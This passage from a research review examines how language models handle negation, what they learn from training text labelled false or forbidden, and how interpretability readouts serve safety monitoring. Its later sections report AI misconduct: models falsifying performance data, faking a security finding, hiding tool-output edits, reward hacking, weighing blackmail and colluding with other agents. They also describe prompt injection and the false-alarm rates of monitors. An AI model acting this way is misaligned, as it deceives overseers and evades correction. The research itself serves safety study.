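Rana summarises the trend with a logistic curve:

$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)}}$$

The curve rises from about 5% when the word was almost impossible to about 45% when it was almost certain. It fits the averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it. The highest rates also come from a rather unfair test, since a model that must answer in one word without using "Paris" cannot correctly name the capital of France.

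Rana describes the outcome as a contest between semantic pressure, which favours the natural answer, and constraint pressure from the ban. The ban's effect is the drop in the word's probability, $P_0 - P_1$, where $P_1$ is the probability with the ban in place. Among prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the average drop was 0.90 when the model's top answer obeyed the ban and 0.19 when it did not. Some gap between these averages is inevitable, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the banned word remains the most likely answer.

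The ban sometimes made the banned word more probable. This happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. It was typical of failures at low pressure, where the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In those prompts, naming the word may have prompted the model to use a word that it was otherwise unlikely to produce. But only 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure prompts were failures, so the ban did not usually backfire.

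Rana also tested whether the model broke the ban when it attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". It attended more to the forbidden word in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this difference in attention does not explain the failures.

### Where a ban succeeds or fails

According to the logit lens, the banned word becomes probable only in the last six of Qwen's 28 layers (22 to 27). Rana split the word's final score into contributions from the parts of each layer. For high-pressure prompts with a ban, the feed-forward network in layer 27 added 12.4 to the score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Feed-forward networks therefore raised the banned word's score the most, whereas Zhou and colleagues blamed shortcut attention heads for wrong answers to negated prompts.

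To test which layers cause the difference, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures. Rana ran the model on each prompt with the ban, but replaced the last token's residual stream at one layer with its value from a run without the ban. The table shows the resulting change in the banned word's probability, in percentage points.

| Layer patched | When the model had obeyed the ban | When it had broken the ban |
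|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Under 1 point either way | Under 1 point either way |
| 18–19 | Up by 1 to 3 | Down by at most 1 |
| 20–23 | Up by 1 to 6 | Down by 5 to 14 |
| 24–25 | Up by 2 to 7 | Down by 14 to 15 |
| 26–27 | Up by 24 to 38 | Down by 11 to 14 |

Undoing the ban at the last token made the word more likely in cases where the model had avoided it and less likely in cases where the model had used it. Rana concludes that the late layers carry the ban's effect in both cases, but in opposite directions.

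The result for layer 27 is true almost by definition, because only the unembedding comes after that layer, so patching there restores the answer the model would have given without the ban. The results for earlier layers are more informative. In successes, patching layer 24 or 25 had little effect, presumably because the remaining layers could still receive information about the ban from elsewhere in the prompt and suppress the word. Most of the suppression therefore reached the last token only in the final layers. In failures, patching layer 24 had as large an effect as patching layer 27, so whatever made the word more likely was already present at layer 24.

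The failures in this test were also unusual because Rana took equal numbers of prompts from each range of $P_0$, which gave extra weight to the rare low-pressure failures in which a ban backfires. In the much more common high-pressure failures, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

These results cover one model and one-word answers. If they generalize, the last token's activations in the middle layers might not show whether the model will avoid a banned concept, because later layers determine that.

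### Longer answers and the game of Taboo

Some reports of bans backfiring are weaker than they sound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models 5,000 prompts of the form "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the banned word was clearly more probable soon after the ban than after the longest filler. Mann and colleagues call this ironic rebound, but their baseline is the same kind of prompt with more text after it. The result may show only that a word is more probable soon after it is mentioned than a thousand tokens later, which could also be true after "Do mention sheep".

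Their study of attention heads is more useful. They disabled the heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time and found that 26.7% made the banned word more likely and 29.7% made it less likely. As in Rana's experiment, parts of the model had opposing effects. About 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

Models obey bans much better when they can express the idea in other words. In the game of Taboo, a player gets someone to guess a word by describing it without using a list of closely related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian cards, with up to 30 words per description. When the models were not told the forbidden words, 25–34% of descriptions followed the rules. When the prompt listed them, 91.2% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions did. GPT-OSS-20B reached 97.4% when it reasoned before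 answering and 72.2% when it did not.

The forbidden words were again ones the models would naturally have used, but Gemma broke the rules far less often than Rana's larger model broke its bans under high pressure. The models and languages differ, but the chance to paraphrase probably explains much of the difference.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to enforce the rules without telling Gemma about them. For each forbidden word, they found the SAE feature that was most active on it in a short sentence, and then steered the model away from the average direction of those features. Only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, which was more than with no ban but far fewer than with an explicit one. However, the right answer was easier to guess from these descriptions. When Gemma guessed, it was among the model's ten most likely answers in 21.1% of cases, compared with 11.3% for descriptions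 written under an explicit ban. Steering may have left the model with most of the associations that a good description needs.

The steering was fairly crude, using one feature per word in one layer, so a better version might work as well as an instruction. Still, the result suggests that a model following an instruction to avoid a concept does more than reduce that concept's activation.

### Judging actions that someone "should not" take

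A ban on a word is much simpler than a ban on an action. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* comes a little closer to testing bans on actions by asking 16 models about 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The study counted disagreement with the "should not" statement as support for robbery.

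By this measure, four small open models supported the proposed actions 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". Support reached 100% when the statement was more complicated ("He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store"). Supporting an action under "should not" means disagreeing with the statement, so the models agreed with "should not" only 23% of the time, almost the same as their 24% agreement with "should". They tended to disagree with either statement, as if the "not" were missing. The rise from 24% to 77% therefore doesn't show that forbidding an action makes models favour it.

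People who read 198 of the responses found that 39 of the 102 counted as support were not really support. By their coding, genuine support across all types of model was 34% under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the complicated version. Simple negation lowered support slightly, as expected if at least some models took account of it. Commercial models were steadier than the small ones but still inconsistent. Support rose from 25% to 34% in American models and fell from 37% to 21% in Chinese ones.

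The paper states that its experiment does not test obedience. The model assesses "He should not rob the store" as an opinion, and the experiment leaves open whether the same model would rob a store after a system prompt told it not to. The experiment does show why an observer cannot assume that a model has understood a prohibition just because the prompt contains one.

### Could a threshold separate wanted from forbidden?

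How strongly a concept is activated carries some information about the instruction. In all nine Claude models, average activation was higher under "think" than under "don't think", and Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes ranked a requested concept above a forbidden one. If an observer could run the same model on the same text with the instruction reversed, the difference between the two readings might be informative.

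A fixed threshold is a much harder test than a difference in averages, because individual readings have to fall on the correct side of it, and averages can differ even when the readings overlap heavily. Ramnauth and Scassellati's effect sizes give a rough idea of the overlap. At the last token, in the best layer, the average difference in readings between a forbidden concept and an unmentioned one was 0.72 times the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the forbidden concept has the higher reading in about 76% of matched pairs, where 50% would be chance. Distinguishing a ban from no mention should also be easier than distinguishing a ban from a request or a mention.

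Averaging over all tokens increases the effect size to 2.11, or about 98% of pairs. But much of the increase presumably comes from the forbidden words in the prompt, which would also be there if the prompt merely mentioned the concept. Similarly, in the J-lens counts, a ban put the target at the top of the list about as often as a mention did. In the test with 40 concepts, the target reached the top five in nearly every trial, whether the prompt asked for it or forbade it. Any cut-off on those counts would either flag most bans or miss many concepts the model was supposed to represent.

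The right threshold would also depend on the layer, the model and the concept. A threshold that worked at a layer two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 would flag almost nothing in the final layer, and Lindsey's examples varied widely across words and sentences.

When an instruction prohibits causing something, even the direction of the difference in activation is uncertain. "Don't think about leaks" may lead a model to represent leaks less, whereas "don't let the gas leak" may lead it to look for every way a leak could happen. A model following the second instruction could easily have higher activation for leaks than a model with no goal of causing or preventing one.

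## What models learn from training text that says "do not do this"

An instruction in a prompt affects only the conversation it appears in. To make a model avoid something everywhere, a developer has to train it, and an obvious way is to use text that labels a claim as false or a behaviour as forbidden. But the developer's purpose does not enter the calculation that updates the model's parameters, so training on warnings about harm could leave the weight $w$ on harm positive or zero even if the developer wants it to be negative. Several experiments have found that models learn the claim or the behaviour and that the warning has little effect.

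### What the training objective rewards

Training on a document adjusts the model so that it predicts each token better from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a document opens with a warning that everything in it is false and continues "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold". One model treats the singer's win as a fact, and another treats it as a hoax. Both can give "gold" a probability of 0.9, in which case both have a loss of about 0.11 on that word. Their answers would differ if a user asked who won the race, but the document doesn't contain that question.

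If the document instead reads "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the model must also predict the word "not". The model that treats the win as a fact might give "not" a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, while the model that treats it as a hoax might give it 0.9, so training now favours the second model. On this account, a "not" inside the sentence should be much easier to learn from than a warning outside it.

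### Six false claims

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six invented claims, including Sheeran's gold medal, a graduate-level Python textbook by Queen Elizabeth II and a 2015 eruption of Vesuvius. For each claim, the researchers generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as true, such as Reddit threads arguing over the money Sheeran spent on a training facility. They then added several sentences before and after each document, stating that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim's documents.

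The belief rate is the share of a model's answers that treat a claim as true. It is based on 50 questions per claim, of four types, including open-ended questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, and questions that check whether the model is doing more than repeating the claim.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
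| Training on documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase in belief. Adding a reminder immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference, which counts against the possibility, raised by Penman, that warnings fail because they make up so little of the text. In the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, belief rose from 12.0% to over 97% even when the documents described the claim as fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 also learned claims that the documents marked as false.

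The 15.3% figure shows that the model could understand the warnings when it read them. While a document is in the prompt, attention can carry information from the warning to the answer. After training, the model gets the question without the document and must rely on its weights, so the warning helps only if training stored it together with the claim. A model's obedience to a prompt that bans a word is therefore poor evidence that it would learn the ban from training text.

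### Corrections and denials

The corrected documents named Noah Lyles, the actual winner of the 100m. They reduced belief considerably, but least for the more plausible claims. Some of the reduction may have little to do with negation, because the corrections also teach a rival fact. A small follow-up in *gabeorosan's Shortform* had a similar problem. Attributing a document to a known fiction author, or having an expert deny its content, seemed to work better than a plain warning. A commenter pointed out that testing a single claim could not show whether the model had learned to heed warnings or to disbelieve that claim. gabeorosan then attributed most of the effect to learned disbelief of the claim and to differences in wording.

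Denials within the sentence worked best, as the example with "not" would suggest. This result makes it less likely that the main finding can be explained charitably, by saying that thousands of angry denials might reasonably lead a reader to suspect the rumour is partly true. If that were the explanation, "Sheeran did not win" should raise as much suspicion as "the following is false".

The 7% came from a claim about an invented person, Brennan Holloway, who the documents said was not a dentist. After training, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist when asked openly, but still tended to fill in "dentist" when completing a sentence. Mayne and colleagues think that repeating "Holloway is not a dentist" had linked the name to dentistry. To test this, they stopped the model from learning to predict words related to dentistry, and the rate fell to 1.6%. A denial can therefore teach a model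 the right answer and also an association with the claim being denied. A feature for dentistry might well be active whenever this model reads Holloway's name, even though all the training text denied that he was a dentist.

### A denial that further training undoes

In a two-phase experiment using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the claim about Vesuvius, Mayne and colleagues showed that some setting of the model's weights can both predict the documents well and deny the claim. This ruled out the absence of such a setting as the reason the model fails to learn the warnings.

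The first phase trained the model on documents with repeated warnings and on 150 open-ended questions about the claim, paired with answers the model had given before any training. Those answers therefore either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while continuing to deny the claim. Its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value it reached without the extra questions.

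In the second phase, they removed the questions and continued training on the documents. Belief in the eruption rose quickly. Belief rose most for the most plausible claims.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have an inductive bias towards treating the claim as true, meaning that training tends to arrive at this solution rather than others that fit the text about equally well. They leave the origin of the bias to future work. The equal losses support their conclusion, though an average over many tokens could hide a small advantage on the few tokens that matter. Either way, a model that passes a test by denying the claim at one point in training may stop denying it after more training on the same documents.

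An informal experiment by the same team gives some evidence about what the model stores. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to reply with the whole document, excluding the paragraph from the loss. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, probably because it could take the claim from the paragraph and so had little need to store it in its weights.

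### Earlier evidence on disclaimers

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already noticed in *Believe It or Not* that disclaimers have little effect. They were studying synthetic document fine-tuning, which implants a belief in a model by training it on many generated documents that treat the belief as true. Developers use the method to shape models' values, and safety researchers use it to build test cases. In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

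In one test, Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but hardly affected belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily spotted the notices. The researchers say that it either didn't use this ability during training or recognised the falsehood and absorbed it anyway.

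Mayne and colleagues found a stronger effect, since models learned even a claim as absurd as Sheeran's medal despite long warnings. The kind of absurdity may explain part of the difference, because a false law of gravity contradicts much of physics while a false sports result contradicts one event. Mayne and colleagues also changed how they generated documents, and they report informally that these changes implant beliefs better.

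One intervention by Slocum and colleagues did prevent belief. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that described the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model went back to the truth. A disclaimer in the same chat format did not prevent belief in plausible facts, so the format alone cannot explain the result. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. But their system prompt also described the claim, and Mayne and colleagues' informal experiment suggests that such a description might prevent belief by itself. Finding out which one matters would require an experiment that varies the description and the instruction to pretend separately.

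### Conversations labelled as bad examples

The behavioural experiment in *Negation Neglect* is closer to pursuit and avoidance than evidence about facts, which are only a partial guide to goals. Mayne and colleagues generated conversations in which an assistant behaves badly and began each with a warning such as "The model should not produce responses like this." They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on these as plain documents rather than in its chat format.

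They then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to three sets of questions. The first matched the kinds of misbehaviour in the training conversations. The second came from earlier research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. The third contained requests for everyday advice where a bad answer could be dangerous. The model misbehaved roughly as often as one trained on the same conversations without warnings, most clearly on questions close to the training conversations. Not every model they tested did this.

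Other readers describe the result as weaker. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, a post on LessWrong, notes that misbehaviour rates with warnings lay between those from unlabelled bad conversations and those from good ones. In a comment, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that the warnings prevented roughly 20–80% of the misbehaviour, depending on the case. "Comparable" is therefore too strong for some of the comparisons, though fair for others. Warnings about behaviour seem to work better than warnings about facts, but not reliably enough for developers to depend on them.

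Training prompts that ask for the bad behaviour can work better than prompts that forbid it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) explicitly requested the behaviour, for instance by telling the model to hard-code a solution so that a program would pass its tests. The model then learned less of the behaviour than it would have without the request. This protection is also partial. Ivanov cites an experiment in which a similar method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) from 79% to 37%, but the rate before training was 0.2%.

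Inoculation, which asks for a behaviour during training, can prevent a model from learning it, while forbidding the behaviour often does not. This is puzzling, but the two results may concern different things. Inoculation is mainly meant to stop a behaviour from spreading to situations where nobody asked for it, whereas warnings fail most clearly on questions that resemble the training text. A warning might also limit that spread while doing little about the behaviour itself. We can't yet tell from these experiments, because the two methods also used different data and training formats. Still, whether a prompt approves or disapproves of a behaviour is not a safe basis for predicting what a model will learn.

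Misaligned answers also don't prove that the model pursues harm. It may have learned to write the kind of reply that appeared in the conversations, and the stronger effect on similar questions is consistent with that explanation.

### Is this a quirk of fine-tuning?

All these experiments further trained a finished model on a narrow subject. One objection is that ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge variety of text, must work differently, because models trained on the Harry Potter books still describe Harry Potter as fictional.

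Mayne and colleagues reply that many other documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, and a model can learn from those sentences directly, as it can from "Sheeran did not win". In an unpublished test, they trained a model on documents of which half asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. The model's belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero, though they gave this figure from memory. They also think later training may help models distinguish fact from fiction.

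Another of the team's observations suggests that a model can treat a claim as fiction even without a label. They trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about a magnitude 9 earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023. When they asked about events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it, for example as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents did not noticeably increase such responses. This is weak evidence because the team now thinks the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, was probably too low in those runs.

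Variety in the training data could also affect what a model learns. If a batch of text contains both the false story and accurate reports of the race, a model that always predicts "Sheeran" will do badly on the accurate reports, so training favors using context. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn how to treat them. They tried to teach this with small-scale training, with mixed or negative results.

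Retracted scientific papers might offer a natural test, because publishers often leave the text unchanged and put a notice at the top. In rough early trials, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about the subject but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it. But the model may have been trained on a copy from before the retraction, so these cases are not clear evidence.

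A more technical objection is that LoRA, the fine-tuning method in these experiments, may change a model's outputs without properly changing its knowledge. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. Mayne and colleagues got stable results at ranks up to 64, the most their training service allowed. They agree that someone should test training on all the weights, but would be surprised if it changed the outcome.

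They also agree that lower learning rates are worth trying. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) provides some evidence on this from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Penman ran long training using two of Mayne and colleagues' claims, and short training, at ten times the learning rate, using newly invented people and things. The table gives the share of answers that treated the content as false.

| Subject of the documents | Learning rate | Without warnings | With warnings |
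|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran's gold medal | 0.00005 | 22% | 22% |
| Holloway the dentist | 0.00005 | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 0.0005 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other inventions | 0.0005 | 7% | 12% |

Only the last row shows any benefit from the warnings, and that benefit is small. The 30% figure has a margin of 20 points either way, so the table is not good evidence that warnings backfire. Penman also used LoRA, so that objection remains open. The amount of training may also matter, since Ivanov notes that repeated warnings worked somewhat better in *Negation Neglect* when training was shorter.

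Penman then showed that the same model can learn that such content is false. Penman's method, Goggles, adds a small network that edits the gradient, the weight changes that training is about to make. Penman first trained this network on other subjects, so that a model learning through it would answer questions as if each document had carried a note saying it was fictional. When the model later learned from new documents without any warning, it treated the content as false in 94% of answers about Sheeran and 76% about Holloway. Training the model directly on suitable answers, alongside the documents, worked at least as well (95% and 100%). Both methods use the answers a model should give later, which the warnings in the text do not supply. This supports the idea that learning to predict the documents does little to determine the model's eventual attitude to them.

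### What a feature log might show

The *Negation Neglect* results described so far cover what models answer and do not show which features changed in training. A model that answers "Sheeran" might have lost all trace of the warning, or it might still represent the story as fabricated without using that information in its answer. The belief rate would be the same in both cases, but the activations would differ.

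Slocum and colleagues examined their models' internal activations, but they had trained those models on documents without disclaimers. They trained a probe to separate true from false general-knowledge statements, then applied it to the implanted falsehoods. The probe usually classified the false version as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods. It gave similar results when models accepted a falsehood because of a prompt rather than training. But the prompted models often abandoned the falsehood when challenged, while the trained ones mostly kept it. The probe's "true" classification therefore did not show how firmly a model held the belief.

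In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, then searched for any single direction that separated the false ones from true statements in general. They found one that worked for most facts but missed the most plausible ones. Part of that direction matched SAE features for hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions. They caution that the direction could also reflect the style of the synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise unusually often. If documents with warnings leave a similar trace, a monitor might detect it, but its users would first have to rule out style as the cause.

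The topic of training documents is easier to detect than whether they affirm or deny a claim. In a small Qwen model trained only on synthetic documents, Slocum and colleagues averaged the change in activations over 2,000 unrelated web texts. When they translated this change into words, many concerned the implanted fact. In a separate test, they asked trained models to name something false they had recently learned, and then something true. The models mentioned the implanted fact about equally often in response to each question. Someone who saw Sheeran and sprinting stand out in a model's activations could reasonably guess what its training documents were about, but not whether they asserted or denied the story.

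Truth probes may also need recalibrating after training. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. Instruction tuning can instead improve how probes handle negation. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes trained on simple statements ranked false negated statements above true ones in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Probes built the same way ranked them correctly after each model was fine-tuned to follow instructions. A probe built before a model was trained on warnings could therefore mislead an observer afterwards, even if the model had kept some record of the warnings.

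Mayne and colleagues have published fine-tuned models and their training data, so other researchers can compare the features of models trained with and without warnings. If features for "Sheeran", "gold" and "fabricated" were all active when the model named Sheeran as the winner, the model would have retained the warning from training but still given the answer it warned against.

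## Harm detected, harm refused and harm intended in safety monitoring

Safety teams want to predict what a model will do, but the concepts active inside it are only indirect evidence. A model needs to represent deception to recognise a scam, for example. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and other dangerous subjects in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they cautioned against reading much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

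The J-lens raises the same question. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described several cases in which alarming words appeared on a model's J-lens list but not in its output. Such a word could mean the model had detected something harmful, was avoiding it, or intended it. In each case, the researchers had other evidence that helps distinguish these possibilities.

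| What the model was doing | Words on the list | What they probably marked | Evidence outside the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 read emails it could have used for blackmail | "leverage", "blackmail" | Detection of an opportunity | No blackmail attempts in 180 runs |
| Opus 4.5 read forged search results | "fake", "injection" | Detection of someone else's deception | The auditor had forged the results |
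| Claude read that a user had taken an overdose | "dangerous" | Detection of a danger to the user | The word was "safe" when the dose was safe |
| Opus 4.6 falsified performance data | "manipulation" | Intent, or awareness of its own action | It typed the false numbers |
| A model trained to cheat at coding began a reply | "fraud", "secretly" | Probably intent | Its training, and comparison with an unmodified model |

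### Detecting an opportunity, a trick and a danger

In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the list of words while it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. Anyone reading the story might think of these words. Just before the model replied, the list also contained "threatening", "murder" and "solution", which the researchers take as a sign that it was considering coercion. But it never attempted blackmail, so an alarm triggered by "blackmail" would have flagged a model that then behaved well.

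Good behaviour in a test doesn't rule out a harmful inclination either. The list also contained "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, that figure fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Neel Nanda cautions in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the removal may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing that it was in a test, which would itself change how it continued. In most of the remaining runs, the model declined because it considered blackmail wrong. "Leverage" therefore marked an opportunity the model had recognised, but didn't show how close the model was to using it.

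The forged search results came from an automated auditor that told Claude Opus 4.5 to look up anything it was curious about. The model searched for interpretability research, and the auditor returned false reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. While the model read them, its list contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which shows that it had detected the attack. "Injection" refers to prompt injection, which hides manipulative text in material a model reads.

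The model's reply then left out the forged reports and described research progress it had made up. An observer who pooled the words from the whole conversation would see "fake" and "fraud" alongside a false reply, and could easily conclude that the words described the model's own plan. Their position inside the search results links them to the auditor's trick. This case impressed Nanda because prompt injection would not have been an obvious explanation for the model's odd reply.

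Other researchers also treat such words as signs of detection. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words related to falsity on the J-lens list to test whether a model disbelieves a statement. "False" and "fake" can therefore mean either that a model doubts what it is reading or that it is about to make something up.

The overdose case gives a cleaner comparison because only the dose differed. A user wrote that all their pain was gone after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", Claude's list contained "safe" and "maximum" for the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. These words must therefore reflect an assessment of the dose. In the base model, before any assistant training, the list was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

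"WARNING" suggests that Claude was preparing to protect the user, which is a reasonable guess about an assistant that Anthropic trained to be helpful. But a model that wanted the user to come to harm would also have to work out that 8,000 mg is dangerous, so the model's reply would be better evidence of its intent than the word "dangerous".

### Words that accompany the model's own misconduct

In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, and it cheated by editing the score file instead of improving the system. The J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" over the sentence in which it decided to make the edit. Anthropic wrote that the J-lens "reveals its intentions" here, with "realistic" probably reflecting an intent to make the data look plausible.

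The falsified file is strong evidence that the model intended to falsify it. The words "manipulation" and "realistic" are weaker evidence. "Manipulation" could be part of the model's plan or its assessment of what it was doing, and "realistic" might just be a word it was likely to write soon. Nobody could tell from the words alone whether the model was falsifying data or checking someone else's data for manipulation.

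In another case from the same audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a security flaw in some code and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. This would have been a useful early warning. But "fake" then stayed on the list while the model alternated between fabricating the flaw and making one more honest attempt, so the word showed which option the model was considering but not which way it was leaning.

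In another case, the model replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value and didn't mention the change. "Hiding" was on its list before the incorrect output arrived. The J-lens researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, so part of the apparent plan to conceal something was probably the model's reading of its instructions. "Secret" appeared immediately after the incorrect output, which fits the later concealment better.

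### Words that the prompt doesn't explain

In the blackmail, forgery and overdose cases, something in the text accounts for the alarming words. With the model trained to cheat at coding, the alarming words appeared on ordinary requests, so they are much better evidence about the model itself.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had first trained this model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making code pass its tests without solving the problem. They then trained it on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The model learned to cheat on a large share of these tasks and began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained directly. Later safety training made it behave well in chat but left some of the misbehaviour in coding work.

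The J-lens researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to four versions of the model, one without this training and one from after each of its three stages. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" were among the top ten in the middle layers. In one example, a user asked for a program to check credit-card numbers and mentioned no tests that the model could cheat on. The researchers made each reply start with "I" and read the list at that word. The list contained "code", "request" and "prompt" for the unmodified model, but mostly words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the other three. Across all 40 prompts, the unmodified model had almost no such words at that position. On prompts unrelated to coding, none of the four had them, which fits a model that had learned to misbehave mainly in code.

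A "fraud" feature that activates when someone asks for a routine program could be very informative for safety monitoring. Nothing in the request explains the activation, so the explanation has to be something in the model, and a disposition to cheat is an obvious candidate. If the model were reading a fraud report instead, the report would explain the activation.

A goal is not the only possible explanation for the signal, because training can also leave a *subject* active in the model. The signal was already substantial after the first stage, when the model had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Those documents may have given the model a disposition to cheat, or linked coding to fraud more generally. Nanda raises a similar concern about models that researchers train to misbehave, since the training may keep its narrow subject active in the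 model all the time.

The signal's changes in the later training stages fit a disposition somewhat better. It grew during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to cheat, and partly faded during safety training. But the model also cheated more and more during reinforcement learning, so its exposure to the subject grew too.

A better control would be a model trained to detect or prevent cheating, using an equal number of documents about the same tricks, and tested on the same 40 prompts. If "fraud" and "secretly" also appeared when this model began a reply, the words would mostly reflect the subject of the training. If they did not, the case for reading them as a malicious goal would be much stronger. None of the four versions was such a model. The unmodified one had neither the goal nor training on the subject, so comparing it with the others cannot separate the effects of the two.

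The same gap affects another case in the paper. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to get high scores for its replies from reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on the model's list even when a user asked for 17 times 23, and they never appeared in a version without the hidden objective. An auditor could learn from these words that the model was doing something unusual involving rewards and biases, but a model trained to *resist* biased scoring might have the same words on its list.

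### A word for the model's objection

One experiment in the paper comes closer to reading an attitude. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they made its reply begin with the option it had *not* chosen. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly on its list. "BUT" was much weaker when the reply began with the preferred option, stated a false fact, or gave an obviously wrong answer about someone else's preference.

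The model's output mostly didn't contain this objection. In 88% of cases, the model argued for the option it had originally rejected. "BUT" therefore reflected the model's original preference better than the output did, and the comparison with the preferred option held the topic constant. This is evidence that a readout can distinguish being for something from being against it.

The word was easy to interpret in this setting because the model had just named a single option. During a long task, a "BUT" could be an objection to the user's plan, to a safety rule or to the model's previous sentence. The preferences were also about which outcome is better, so someone would still need to test whether a model reacts the same way when it is about to cause harm.

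### Colluding agents and honest ones

A matched comparison shows how often alarming words appear in models that have done nothing wrong. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) studied groups of four DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents. In some runs, two of the agents had secret instructions to work together against the group's task. The researchers read each colluding agent's J-lens list just before it replied, then replaced its secret instructions with honest ones, left the rest of the prompt the same, and read the list again.

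| Words on the list | Colluding agents (of 100) | Same agents with honest instructions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Any word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse | 86 | 33 |
| Remorse, such as "regret" | 51 | 3 |
| Concealment, such as "unauthorized" | 14 | 1 |

The words clearly help distinguish colluding agents from honest ones, but a third of the honest agents had them too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents collude. An alarm based on all these words would flag 86 of the colluders and about 3,270 honest agents, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct. An alarm based only on remorse would miss half the colluders, but about one alarm in seven would be correct.

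These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Molinari and Bettineschi chose words that were unusually common on the colluders' lists, so the chosen words fit these particular agents well. The colluders' prompts also contained the plan, so the words may partly reflect what the agents had read, unlike the words in the model trained to cheat.

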